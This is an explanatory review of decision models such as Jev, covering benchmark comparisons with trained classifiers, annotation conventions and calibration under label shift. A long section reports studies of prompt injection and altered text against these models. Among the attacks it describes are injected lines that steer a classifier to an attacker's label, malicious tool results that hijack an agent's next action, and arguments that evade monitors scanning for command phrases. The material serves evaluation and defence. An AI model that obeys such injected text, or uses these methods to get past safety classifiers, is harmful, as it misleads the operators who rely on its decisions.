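The replacement was Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option the caller provides, instead of text. The start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, and Kumari's *What is Jev?* (2026) traces the name to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgement.

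Larger companies followed within weeks. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced an open-source decision model on 1 October. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026) describes Microsoft-Decision-1, which came out the same month. OpenAI announced its Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, on 29 September and later opened it to all customers. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers* reports that OpenAI's model ranked eighth and fourteenth in two rankings of decision models, led by two newer products, Liquid's D1 Ultra and Base Lab's Elephant-1. Šuppa and Kopčan tested neither of these leaders, so their results may understate what the best decision models could do by late 2026.

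A request to Jev contains a state, which is the text or data to judge, and one or more questions about it. A yes/no question returns the probability of "yes". A choice question returns a probability for each of up to 255 named options, and a score question does the same for 2 to 10 ordered levels. Jev answers each question independently.

Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives the example of a company that sends Jev a customer's card transactions, account details and latest message, and asks, "Is the customer requesting a refund?" If Jev returns 0.93 and the company's threshold is 0.85, the company's software follows up with a choice question with the options "refund", "store credit" and "unclear", for which Jev might return 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The software then uses those numbers to select an action. Jev keeps no memory between requests, so the only information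 it has about the company's rules is what the request contains.

Decision models are closely related to ordinary LLMs. Cloudflare built Clef from the open LLM Qwen3.8-27B, and Microsoft built its model from the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Researchers were reading label probabilities from language models years before these products existed. When Šuppa and Kopčan did this with the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B, using questions they had optimised for Jev, it scored a median of only 1.7 points below Clef. Šuppa and Kopčan's findings therefore probably apply to LLM classifiers in general.

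### How the study chose papers and judged a replacement

Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 papers from four leading language-processing conferences held between January 2024 and September 2026. A paper qualified if its model chose from a fixed set of labels, a scale or a list of candidates, and if its data and scoring method were available or close to reproducible. They picked 24 qualifying papers by hand to cover different subjects and kinds of output, and fixed the list before seeing any model's answers. They chose 15 of the 24 as likely hard cases, so the overall success rate describes this sample, not classification tasks in general.

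One paper had no usable test set. The other 23 supplied 46 test sets, all in English, which form a benchmark called TDM-Gauntlet. For each test set, Šuppa and Kopčan kept the paper's metric and its training and test split, although they had to reconstruct parts of some sets. They copied the label definitions word for word and took the instructions from the paper's own LLM prompt or annotation guidelines. Jev received no labelled examples, and it received only the label names if the original model had received only those.

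They counted a replacement as successful if Jev scored no more than 0.5 points below the published method. This rule ignores sampling noise, so they also tested each difference for statistical significance, correcting for the 46 comparisons. Jev was significantly better on 8 sets and significantly worse on 30. The other 8 were inconclusive, and 4 of these are among the 12 successes.

### Where Jev matched the published method

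The table shows nine of the test sets. Each row uses the original paper's metric, so scores are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the score of the paper's best zero-shot LLM. If the paper reported no zero-shot result, the column gives the score of its best LLM with a few examples in the prompt.

| Test set | What the model decides | Published method trained on task labels? | Jev | Published method | Prompted LLM |
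|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FENICE | Whether a summary is faithful to a story | no | 77.4 | 65.7 | none |
| XSTest | Whether a chatbot complied, refused or partly refused | no | 87.0 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| SciPrompt arXiv | Which of 53 fields a paper belongs to | on a few examples | 79.0 | 70.2 | 54.9 |
| BIORC800 | What role a sentence plays in a medical abstract | yes | 90.8 | 90.8 | 47.6 |
| INLI | Whether a statement follows from a text, openly or by implication | yes | 76.8 | 92.4 | 77.0 |
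| LifeTox | Whether a piece of advice is safe | yes | 78.4 | 96.5 | 74.4 |
| SMARTER Implicit Hate | Which of six kinds of indirect hate a post contains | yes | 41.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| EZ-STANCE A | Whether a tweet is for, against or neutral on a topic | yes | 60.7 | 81.2 | 49.9 |
| MADE | Which of 1,154 codes apply to a medical-device report | yes | 32.9 | 54.0 | 43.0 |

Jev matched or beat the published method on all eight sets where that method had no training on the paper's labels. Some of these methods were older general models given a prompt, so Jev's lead partly reflects progress in such models. The papers reported results for a prompted LLM on 30 sets, and Jev scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower on 22 of them.

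Trained methods were much harder to replace. Two of Jev's four successes against them came on SciPrompt datasets where the published method was trained on only a handful of examples. The other two came on BIORC800 and a task that sorts computer-science abstracts into seven categories. The published methods for these were trained on the full data, and Jev tied on one and led by 0.6 points on the other.

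The number of labels seems to matter less than the success counts suggest. Jev succeeded on five of the six sets with two labels, but none of the five published methods it matched had trained on the paper's labels, so these successes don't show that yes/no tasks no longer need training. On the sixth set, LifeTox, the published method was trained, and Jev trailed it by 18 points.

Some comparisons are uneven, some in Jev's favour and others in the published model's. The inputs behind FENICE's best published result are unavailable, so Jev's 11.7-point lead is over a weaker version of the method. In a dataset that matches cybersecurity reports to attack techniques, experts made the labels by reviewing the published model's top 20 suggestions, which gave that model an advantage.

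Other companies' decision models had similar strengths and weaknesses to Jev. Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same requests to Clef, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft-Decision-1 for every set except one, which was too expensive. They sorted results by whether a model matched the published method, fell between it and the prompted LLM, or fell below both. The models landed in the same group as Jev on most of these 45 sets: 39 for Clef, 41 for Luna and 37 for Microsoft's model.

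Clef was much better than Jev on several sets built from public collections of customer requests. It also did better on BANKING77, a set of questions to a bank, scoring 94.2 to Jev's 79.7, according to Cloudflare's own figures, reprinted in IT之家's *Cloudflare 推出开放权重决策 AI 模型 Clef-omni，新增支持音频 / 视频输入*. Clef's training might have included similar data, but Šuppa and Kopčan did not test any of the models for contamination.

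### Annotation rules that label names leave out

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each of the 34 sets where Jev fell short. They attributed 18 of the shortfalls to an annotation convention, meaning a rule for applying a label that the label's name does not state. They attributed four to a very large number of labels, one to probabilities that were too coarse, and 11 to other or unclear causes. An LLM drafted the causes and one of the researchers checked them, changing 7 of the 34. The two researchers marked several assignments as low-confidence, so 18 is a rough count.

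The SMARTER Implicit Hate set shows how a labelling convention causes errors. Annotators labelled 150 of its 900 social-media posts "Incitement to Violence". They used this label for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's group, although its name suggests a call to attack someone. A post that calls a racist organisation the country's last hope does not ask anyone to do anything violent, so a careful reader who had only the six label names might choose "White Grievance" instead. Jev labelled 85 posts "Incitement to Violence", so it found at most 57% of the 150.

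A model trained on these annotators' labels can learn the rule without anyone writing it down. Jev's answers may follow ordinary English well and still count as errors.

If missing rules cause the errors, adding the rules should fix some of them. Šuppa and Kopčan took 65 sentences that state a convention from improved questions that an automatic search had produced, and added them to the original questions. After adjusting for class frequencies in both versions, the average score rose by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.4). The complete improved questions raised it by 14.4 points. Removing the rules from the improved questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, but this drop was not statistically significant, nor was it clearly larger than the drop from removing the same amount of other text.

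The benefit also varied widely. On EZ-STANCE, two of the three sets of added rules raised the score by more than 9 points. On SMARTER Implicit Hate, one set of rules lowered the score by 0.8 points and another raised it by 2.5, but neither change was significant.

Including an annotation rule in the question may also not help much. In TB-Dense, a dataset about the order of events in news stories, annotators had to answer "vague" unless they were 80% confident of a particular order. The original question quoted this rule, and Jev scored 54.4 against 68.6 for the published method. One of the improved questions replaced the long instructions with a short, plain description of each option, and scored 62.4 with a small statistical model fitted to Jev's answers. Stating the 80% threshold probably doesn't help a model identify which sentences the annotators found that clear.

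These tests support the idea that annotators' rules matter, but a sentence or two of explanation recovered only a small part of what labelled examples contain. Another possible reason is that Jev sometimes follows an option's name even when the attached definition differs from it, as it did in other experiments that Šuppa and Kopčan cite.

Jev also did worse on tasks with many labels. It reached a median of 87% of the published score on tasks with at most ten labels, and 61% on tasks with a hundred or more. It did not match the published method on any of the five sets with over 300 labels. In the cybersecurity task, for example, it had to rank 737 attack techniques from their names and descriptions, while the published model had learned from labelled reports.

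In the case of coarse probabilities, Jev scored zero on the paper's metric because the published method needs very small probabilities and Jev rounds to two decimal places. Its first choice was still right 92.6% of the time.

### Why a change of rules is hard to notice

A mismatch between how a model applies a label and how the annotators apply it is a difference in P(Y|X), the probability of each class given the input. This difference can arise even when the inputs stay the same. If the online shop moves damaged parcels from the returns department to delivery, customers will still describe broken lamps as they always have, but a general model that classified their messages correctly before the change will now get them wrong, without any attack or unusual message.

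A trained classifier has this problem too. Its advantage in TDM-Gauntlet comes from having learned one group of annotators' rules, and it would keep applying them after the shop changed its policy, until the shop retrained it on new labels. With a general model, the shop could edit the question the same day, but it should probably test the new wording before trusting it, because adding rules produced only a small average gain.

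Several common checks would miss the change. An OOD detector would not flag the messages, because nothing in them is new. Stability tests would not reveal the change either. Microsoft reports that altering inputs in eight ways changed its model's decisions with an average probability of 1.3%, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft’s Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol*. A model that applied the wrong rule every time could do equally well on that measure.

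Adding a second decision model may not help much either. Clef, Luna and Microsoft-Decision-1 all scored below the published method on each of the 17 convention sets they were tested on. These scores don't show whether the models made mistakes on the same items, but models that all interpret a label literally will often give the same wrong answer.

Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its labels were clear enough to explain in a prompt. Jev did well on some tasks with detailed annotation guidelines and badly on many without them. An operator therefore has to check the model's answers against a sample its own staff have labelled. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft similarly tells developers to validate the model on examples representative of their intended use.

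### What 500 labels recover

Šuppa and Kopčan next measured how much of Jev's shortfall a small number of labels could remove. They used 13 tasks, counting three ways of scoring the same student essays separately. Eight were ones they had picked because conventions seemed to cause a large gap, and a fixed rule selected the other five. Each method had 500 training labels, plus a further set for choosing between versions. They expressed the results as the share of the gap closed:

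$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{s - s_{\text{prompt}}}{s_{\text{paper}} - s_{\text{prompt}}}$$

Here s is the new score, s_prompt is Jev's score with instructions alone, and s_paper is the published method's score. On SMARTER Implicit Hate, Jev scored 41.9 with instructions alone and the published method scored 60.0, a gap of 18.1 points. A specialised classifier trained on the 500 labels scored 56.2, which closes 14.3 points, or 79%, of the gap.

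One method left Jev unchanged and improved its questions:

1. An LLM writes alternative questions, some of which divide the task into several smaller ones.
2. Jev answers them for 400 labelled examples.
3. For each question, a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns to predict the correct label from Jev's probabilities.
4. The LLM sees the best questions and the worst errors, and writes new variants. This repeats for four rounds.
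5. The best question or combination on the separate validation labels becomes the classifier.

Because of the third step, Jev's first choice doesn't have to be right. If Jev consistently gives "Incitement to Violence" a probability of 0.3 on posts praising hate groups and 0.05 on others, the regression can learn that 0.3 is enough to identify a post praising hate groups.

The alternatives were fine-tuning a small encoder, usually RoBERTa-large or DeBERTa-v3-large, and fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

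| Method | Median gap closed | Tasks where it matched the published method |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with instructions only | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev with adjusted probabilities | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev with optimised questions | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The difference between 72% and 59% is weak evidence that optimised questions beat a small trained classifier. Without TB-Dense, where encoder training was unstable, the two were equivalent to within 2 points on average. The fine-tuned LLM has a clearer advantage. It scored 3.7 points higher than the optimised questions on average, and was significantly better on 6 of the 13 tasks and significantly worse on none.

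Šuppa and Kopčan developed the question search on the eight chosen tasks, including their test data, which could have inflated its results there. But the median on the five tasks selected by rule was also 72%, and the results ranged from 33% to 106%. Questions written for Jev also improved the results of Clef, its smaller version Clef-flash, Luna and Microsoft-Decision-1 by 14.6 to 20.3 points on average, once the regression had been refitted to each model's answers.

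The choice between the methods may depend on cost. A search over questions cost a median of $1.66, took 11 minutes, and did not require users to have their own graphics processor. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B took about an hour on an expensive graphics processor. Both methods are cheap compared with having people label hundreds of examples.

These results favour combining a strong general model with labels from the task. But each paper's training and test data generally came from the same source, so the study measures how well a model learns one set of rules, not how it performs under distribution shift. Stacey and colleagues found that fine-tuning made Gemini 2.0 Flash worse on hard unfamiliar data. The fine-tuned Qwen could have a similar weakness that TDM-Gauntlet would not reveal.

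### Other zero-shot classifiers

A decision model is one of several ways to classify text without labels. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 earlier models on 22 English datasets covering topic, sentiment, intent (what a user wants) and emotion. None had training on those datasets that its developers had disclosed, although the public texts could still have been in its general training data. The models fall into four main families, besides a few untrained encoders that served as a baseline:

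- Inference models, like the versions of BART-L and DeBERTa-L in the 2023 ChatGPT study, judge whether each label description follows from the text.
- Embedding models turn the text and each label description into lists of numbers and choose the closest label.
- Rerankers, which developers train to sort search results, score how relevant each label description is to the text.
- Instruction-following LLMs see the labels as a multiple-choice question, and the option with the highest probability becomes the answer.

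The table gives the best model in each family by average macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Family | Best model | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| LLM | Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding | GTE-large | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Inference | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

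Training for the right kind of comparison seems to help more than adding a few billion parameters. Qwen3-8B, an LLM of the same size and family as the best reranker, averaged 0.66. The two models scored almost the same on topic and sentiment, but the reranker led by 0.22 on intent and 0.17 on emotion. The size of the lead is uncertain because intent has only three datasets and emotion only two.

Aarab limited the LLMs to 12 billion parameters because the study was about fast, cheap classifiers, and published it before the first decision models appeared. The study therefore doesn't show how rerankers compare with Jev or the largest LLMs. It shows that zero-shot performance depends heavily on the task. Every family's best model scored at least 0.84 on sentiment, while no model scored above 0.51 on emotion. One of the two emotion datasets has 32 classes, and how annotators separate similar feelings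 may account for some of the errors, although Aarab did not investigate the causes.

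## Decision models under altered text and injected instructions

Decision models return probabilities over options the caller defines. Šuppa and Kopčan tested them mostly on ordinary text. Their results don't show what happens when someone tries to make a model answer wrongly. An attacker can change a message's wording or add an instruction addressed to the model.

Studies from September and October 2026 tested models with both altered text and injected instructions. Models that withstood altered text often obeyed injected instructions. Many alterations that seemed to cause errors were not real successes, because they had changed the correct answer.

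### Why injected instructions are a separate problem

A customer of the online shop who wants a complaint about a late parcel sent to the billing department could keep rewording it, or add a line telling the classifier to choose "billing". The added line might make the classifier answer "billing" even if it would classify the complaint correctly without that line.

A specialised classifier, such as a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder, cannot follow instructions in a message. Training fixes its task and labels, and it uses all of the text as evidence about which label fits. The added line may still change its answer because the word "billing" is common in billing messages, but only as any other change of wording might.

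An LLM or decision model takes its task from the request, so it has to distinguish the shop's instructions from the text it is meant to classify. Because it follows written instructions, the shop can use it without training it, but a customer can also try to redirect it with instructions of their own.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this explanation. It tested eight open decision models with attacks developed against Jev. Two of these models choose an option by comparing numerical representations of texts, and do not follow instructions. Injected commands reversed 44% and 49% of their correct decisions, compared with 59 to 84% for the other six. But the two models were right only about half the time without an attack, so the comparison covers fewer questions. The commands still affected them substantially, presumably because the added words changed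 the representation of the text.

Training a model for a single job does not remove the weakness if the model still reads instructions. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of trained safety classifier. One misleading statement made Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned LLM, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged before. On another task, the same statement made Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier trained to detect injected instructions, flag more of them.

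### Altering the operator's own instruction

An earlier benchmark, *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), altered the operator's instruction instead of the content. It added typing errors, synonyms and irrelevant phrases to prompts, mainly to imitate ordinary users' mistakes. A customer can't edit the shop's question, but a badly worded question can affect the model's decision on every message.

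The researchers measured the relative loss in performance. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, for example, the loss is 20%. Across the datasets, the loss averaged 8% for GPT-4 and the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2, 13% for Flan-T5-large, 18% for ChatGPT, 51% for Llama 2 13B and 69% for Vicuna 13B. Flan-T5-large has only 0.8 billion parameters, and the researchers saw no clear correlation between size and robustness.

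This comparison is a weak test of whether larger models are more robust, because the models also differ in their training. Vicuna scored only 21% on SST-2 film reviews with the original instructions, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to return a usable label. GPT-4 received only instructions altered to mislead ChatGPT, which makes its result look better. Among three sizes of Llama 2 with the same fine-tuning, larger models were usually more robust, but not always. Adding three solved examples to the prompt helped more reliably than increasing model size, cutting the average performance loss across models from about 33% to 21%.

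### Choosing and checking the attacks

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of altered content with injected instructions. Its text tasks come from 16 sources, some public projects built on decision models. The models identify spam and unsafe content, route customer requests, select software tools, judge search results, assess security incidents, and make decisions for a robot arm and a simulated car. Film reviews and general-knowledge questions test more basic language skills.

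The researchers altered texts using feedback from only one model, Jev, then tested five other models on the same 10,093 alterations. For the injection tests, they chose one wrong answer per question and added a short text promoting it. They used four versions of this text and placed it either in the content or in the operator's question. The shop's customers can add text only to the content.

Each altered text then had to pass a label-consistency check. Two LLMs, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both had to answer the question with the correct label without being shown it. Texts with injected instructions skipped this check because their original content was intact.

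For the final test set, the researchers favoured attacks that had fooled more of the six models, while keeping a range of tasks. GPT-5 checked the altered texts for changes in meaning, and people made the final decision on each one. This left 141 altered texts and 374 injections, which the researchers used to test 30 model configurations, 24 of which had not been used to select the attacks. All 30 are decision models, so the study does not compare them with ordinary LLMs or fixed-label encoders.

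### Success rates on the first six models

The table gives results from before the final selection. Each figure is the percentage of initially correct answers that at least one attack made wrong. The second column counts only alterations that passed the label check, and the last two columns cover instructions placed in the content.

| Model | Altered text, unchecked | Altered text, checked | Injection, any wrong answer | Injection, attacker's chosen answer |
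|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7 | 36.6 | 46.3 | 41.9 |
| KEV | 49.1 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| AutoTrust | 48.8 | 12.5 | 57.2 | 53.3 |
| OpenJEV | 45.4 | 12.8 | 67.2 | 62.4 |
| Bosun | 38.9 | 22.5 | 45.9 | 39.6 |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 12.1 |

Jev's rates on altered text are high partly because the researchers developed the alterations against Jev. The rates for altered text and injection are also not directly comparable, because the number of attempts per item differs.

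The models can still be compared within each column. AutoTrust and OpenJEV were the hardest to fool with checked alterations and the easiest to redirect with instructions. For example, changing a single letter in "awful" made four of the six models classify a hostile film review as positive, but AutoTrust and OpenJEV still classified it correctly. Given an injected instruction to pick the wrong tool for a request to find a house, AutoTrust and OpenJEV followed it, while KEV and Bosun did not.

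### Thirty models on the final test set

The next table shows accuracy in per cent on the final test set, before and after each attack. The averages weight every model equally.

| Model | Text before alteration | Altered text | Text before injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 6 used in selection | 88.4 | 47.2 | 91.2 | 27.4 |
| Average of 24 held out | 78.7 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 37.4 |
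| Jev | 97.9 | 27.0 | 98.1 | 8.3 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 91.4 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 57.2 |
| Perplexity Decider 27B | 94.3 | 75.9 | 93.6 | 36.9 |
| OneJev-27B | 87.2 | 62.4 | 89.6 | 8.3 |
| OneJev-4B | 76.6 | 57.4 | 77.5 | 39.3 |
| NeoHorse-4B | 77.2 | 55.9 | 76.7 | 58.1 |
| GLiNER2.5 340M | 49.6 | 46.8 | 45.5 | 16.6 |

The held-out models are the better guide to decision models in general, because the researchers chose attacks that worked on the other six. The held-out models still lost an average of 19 percentage points on altered text and 39 on injections. These losses don't show how often a typical attack succeeds, because the attacks had already worked on other models.

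A model's loss on altered text was a poor predictor of its loss on injections. Across the 24 held-out models, the correlation between the two losses was about 0.2, and it was about zero without the three models that were least accurate before the attacks.

Those three include GLiNER2.5. Altered text changed only 11.4% of its correct answers, a lower rate than any other model's, but injections steered it to the attacker's answer in 55.3% of cases. It would be a poor choice even for an operator worried only about altered wording, because its accuracy on ordinary text was about 50%.

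Larger models did better on altered text and worse on injections. The six held-out models with 26 or 27 billion parameters averaged 68% on altered text, compared with 54% for the six with 4 billion. With injections, the large models averaged 26% and the small ones 47%, although the large ones had been more accurate before the attack. The large models may have done worse because they follow instructions better, but the way the attacks were chosen could also have contributed. AutoTrust, one of the six models used to choose the attacks, has the same base model as the held-out KEV-27B, so the chosen injections may work especially well on similar models.

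Tests of 17 configurations that read images gave similar results. Altered images succeeded least often against Perplexity's model, at 3.2%, but an instruction added to the question steered it to the attacker's answer 45.7% of the time. Blur, noise and similar changes fooled five models on 47 to 70% of items before label checks and 25 to 47% after them. Subtler changes, optimised on three open models, fooled seven of ten other models on fewer than 10% of items after the checks.

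### Why estimates for the same model differ so much

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) reports that injections succeeded far less often against the same version of Jev than in the tests by Hu and colleagues. In its 510 cases, an assistant reads the result of an earlier action and Jev chooses the assistant's next one. Malicious text in that result led Jev to choose the attacker's action in 9 cases (1.8%). Trying 24 further variations per case raised this to 3.5%. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, injected commands reversed 76.6% of Jev's correct decisions, while rewording reversed 13.4%.

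Differences in the effort put into the attacks explain part of the gap. Wu and Lim began with fixed attack texts written for other systems. Hu and colleagues used an LLM to write new attacks for each question and improve them based on Jev's answers. Their injections succeeded only about a quarter of the time on the first attempt.

In 468 of Wu and Lim's cases, Jev strongly favored a safe action at first and the attacker's text was only part of a longer result. Only one of these attacks succeeded. The online shop is more exposed because a customer writes the whole message and many messages could plausibly belong to two departments.

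How often injected text succeeds also depends on the task. Li and colleagues compared Jev with five ordinary LLMs from the GPT and GLM families. When the task was to block harmful requests, simple injected instructions reversed no more than 6% of any system's blocks, and text imitating an official verdict got none of the requests past Jev. But in phishing detection, similar text led Jev to let through 19 to 29% of the emails it had flagged. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev is more vulnerable when it has to weigh many clues than when it can check for a listed hazard.

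Attacks can also succeed without a command. Hu and colleagues found that unsound arguments for wrong answers reversed 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions, compared with 92.0% for the most effective type of command. A monitor that looks only for instructions would miss most of these arguments, since only 17 of the 536 contained typical command phrases.

A confidence threshold gave limited protection. Hu and colleagues took answers that were correct and had a stated confidence of at least 0.8 before the attack. Under attack, 58.7% of the answers still met the threshold, and 23.5% of those were wrong. For the two kinds of command placed in the content, more than 95% of the answers that met the threshold were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the overall error rate among answers that met it to 7.9%, but only 37.7% of answers did.

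### When the alteration changes the correct answer

Label checks cut the success rate of altered text against Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%, and against AutoTrust from 48.8% to 12.5%. Across the six models, the checks eliminated 42 to 74% of the apparent failures. Bosun looked the most robust of the six before the checks and the second least robust afterwards.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an automated attack on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The original review says that the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success, although a person would probably call the new sentence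 negative too.

*TCAB* (2022) gives an even clearer case, in which an attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a negative review.

The problem is worse on tasks where a small edit can change the answer. In NevIR, one of the sources used by Lan and colleagues, the model must choose which of two passages answers a query when the difference depends on a negation. Attacks on the multiple-choice version succeeded against Jev 98.0% of the time when unchecked and 20.4% when checked. On multiple-choice questions about film reviews, the rate fell only from 93.9% to 73.5%.

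The checks can be too strict, because they also reject alterations that mislead the checking LLMs but would not mislead a person. The true success rate against Jev may therefore lie between the checked and unchecked figures. The success rate also depends on how researchers count rejected examples. In the study by Hu and colleagues, removing them from the total lowered the overall rate from 55.1% to 46.3%, while counting them as failed attacks, as Lan and colleagues do, lowered it to 32.3%. The reviewers are also fallible. On 50 examples that Claude Opus 5.5 labelled separately, Hu and colleagues' stricter review agreed with its labels only 74% of the time.

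Older studies disagree about how common invalid examples are. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) concludes that attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing the sentiment of the original sentence. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that over 80% of successful automated attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with only 58% of sentences that people had altered by hand.

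When Morris and colleagues required one attack to use closer synonyms, stay closer to the original text's overall meaning and keep the grammar correct, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the altered texts that these requirements ruled out still fit their original labels, since an ungrammatical review can still be clearly positive.

No standard correction can therefore fix the attack success rates reported in older benchmarks. AdvGLUE has less of this problem than most because people checked the examples it kept. In benchmarks without such checks, a high success rate may reflect fragile classifiers, edits that changed the correct answers, or both.

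Wrong labels also cause harm when developers train on attacked examples. Morris and colleagues found that training on the original attack's output lowered a classifier's accuracy, while training on the stricter version's output did not. Before the shop trains its classifier on altered messages, its staff should check which department each message now belongs to.

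## Confidence thresholds when class frequencies change

In the attacks on Jev, a confidence threshold let many wrong answers through. A threshold can also become unreliable when some classes become more common and others rarer, even without an attacker or unusual messages.

Coverage is the share of answers that pass the threshold without a human check, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Operators usually choose the threshold using past messages with known labels, so the selective risk they measure applies to the class frequencies of that period.

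*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) describes a bank that passes a customer's message to a person whenever its model is less than 90% confident. When the bank chose this threshold, one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are. Complaints and other messages each read as they did before, so this is a pure label shift.

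### How the outage changes precision

Suppose the bank's model recognises 90% of complaints and wrongly labels 5% of other messages as complaints. The table gives the results for 1,000 messages.

| | Before the outage | After the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 100 | 400 |
| Complaints labelled "complaint" | 90 | 360 |
| Other messages labelled "complaint" | 45 | 30 |
| Precision of the label "complaint" | 67% | 92% |
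| Complaints the model misses | 10 | 40 |
| Error rate of the label "not a complaint" | 1.2% | 6.6% |

During the outage, precision for the "complaint" label rises from 67% to 92%, although the model is no better at recognising complaints. The error rate for the other label also rises, from about 1 in 87 to 1 in 15. Both changes reverse when the outage ends. A bank that measured precision during the outage would then expect 8% of its "complaint" labels to be wrong, but 33% would be.

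### Adjusting a probability to new frequencies

If the bank knows the new class frequencies, it can correct each probability:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{w_y \, p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_k w_k \, p_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)}, \qquad w_y = \frac{q_y}{\pi_y}$$

Here p_old(y|x) is the model's probability that message x belongs to class y, π_y is the old frequency of that class, and q_y is the new one. The weight w_y is above 1 for classes that have become more common. The denominator, a sum over all classes k, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

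In the bank's case, the weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for complaints and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 for other messages. A message with a 90% probability of not being a complaint just meets the threshold before correction. Its weighted values are 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for "not a complaint" and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for "complaint", so the corrected probability is only 60% and a person should check the message. For a message with a 60% probability of being a complaint, the correction raises that probability to 90%, so the message no longer needs a check.

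The correction follows from Bayes' rule. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates that even the best possible classifier for the old frequencies needs it. The correction assumes that the classifier's old probabilities were accurate, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. The formula also can't correct a probability of zero, since zero times any weight is still zero.

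The bank usually won't know the new frequencies, but it can estimate them without labels. It starts from the old frequencies, corrects the class probabilities for every new message, and averages them across messages to get a new estimate of each class's frequency. It repeats the correction and averaging with the latest estimate until the estimate stops changing. This procedure is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM).

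For a trained classifier, EM starts from the class frequencies in the training data. A zero-shot model has no training data for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues started from its average prediction on a set of earlier messages, which they call the model's implicit prior.

### Jev and DeBERTa under simulated changes

Iqbal and colleagues tested three decision models: Jev, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B. They compared these models with the two open LLMs that Tev1 and Nimble are built on, and with two classifiers trained on each task, DeBERTa-v3-large and a simple model based on word counts. They resampled the test items of five public datasets to change only the class frequencies. Their main tests used 50 randomly drawn sets of frequencies that were moderate on average.

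To measure calibration, they sorted answers into 15 bands by stated confidence and calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. The table gives calibration error in percentage points and macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much more Jev's calibration error grew than DeBERTa's under the shifts.

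| Dataset | What the model decides | Macro-F1, Jev | Macro-F1, DeBERTa | Calibration error, Jev | Calibration error, DeBERTa | Extra growth for Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | What a user wants from an assistant | 97.8 | 98.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| HWU64 | What a user wants from a home assistant | 90.8 | 93.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| TREC-6 | What type of answer a question needs | 92.2 | 97.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | +1.0 |
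| FPB | Whether financial news is good, bad or neutral | 75.2 | 87.0 | 9.5 | 11.1 | +1.7 |
| HateXplain | Whether a post is hateful, offensive or neither | 51.4 | 70.3 | 27.9 | 14.1 | −0.8 |

After correction for the study's 35 tests, the difference in growth was significant only on FPB, the financial sentiment dataset. The same was true of the threshold results, for which the researchers set each model's threshold to accept 80% of the development set, a separate labelled sample. On FPB, the shifts raised Jev's selective risk by 2.5 points more than DeBERTa's.

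Even this difference is weak evidence that Jev is more fragile. When the researchers drew five other sets of 50 frequencies, the extra growth in calibration error on FPB ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 points, and it averaged 0.4 points across 2,000 draws. They had also used FPB's test items to check their code before they finalized the analysis.

The shift added far fewer errors than the models already made without it. On FPB, Jev's selective risk at the 80% threshold was 20.5% on the original data and averaged 20.9% over 200 shifted versions. DeBERTa's was 7.9%. On HateXplain, 42.4% of the answers Jev's threshold accepted were wrong, compared with 22.4% for DeBERTa.

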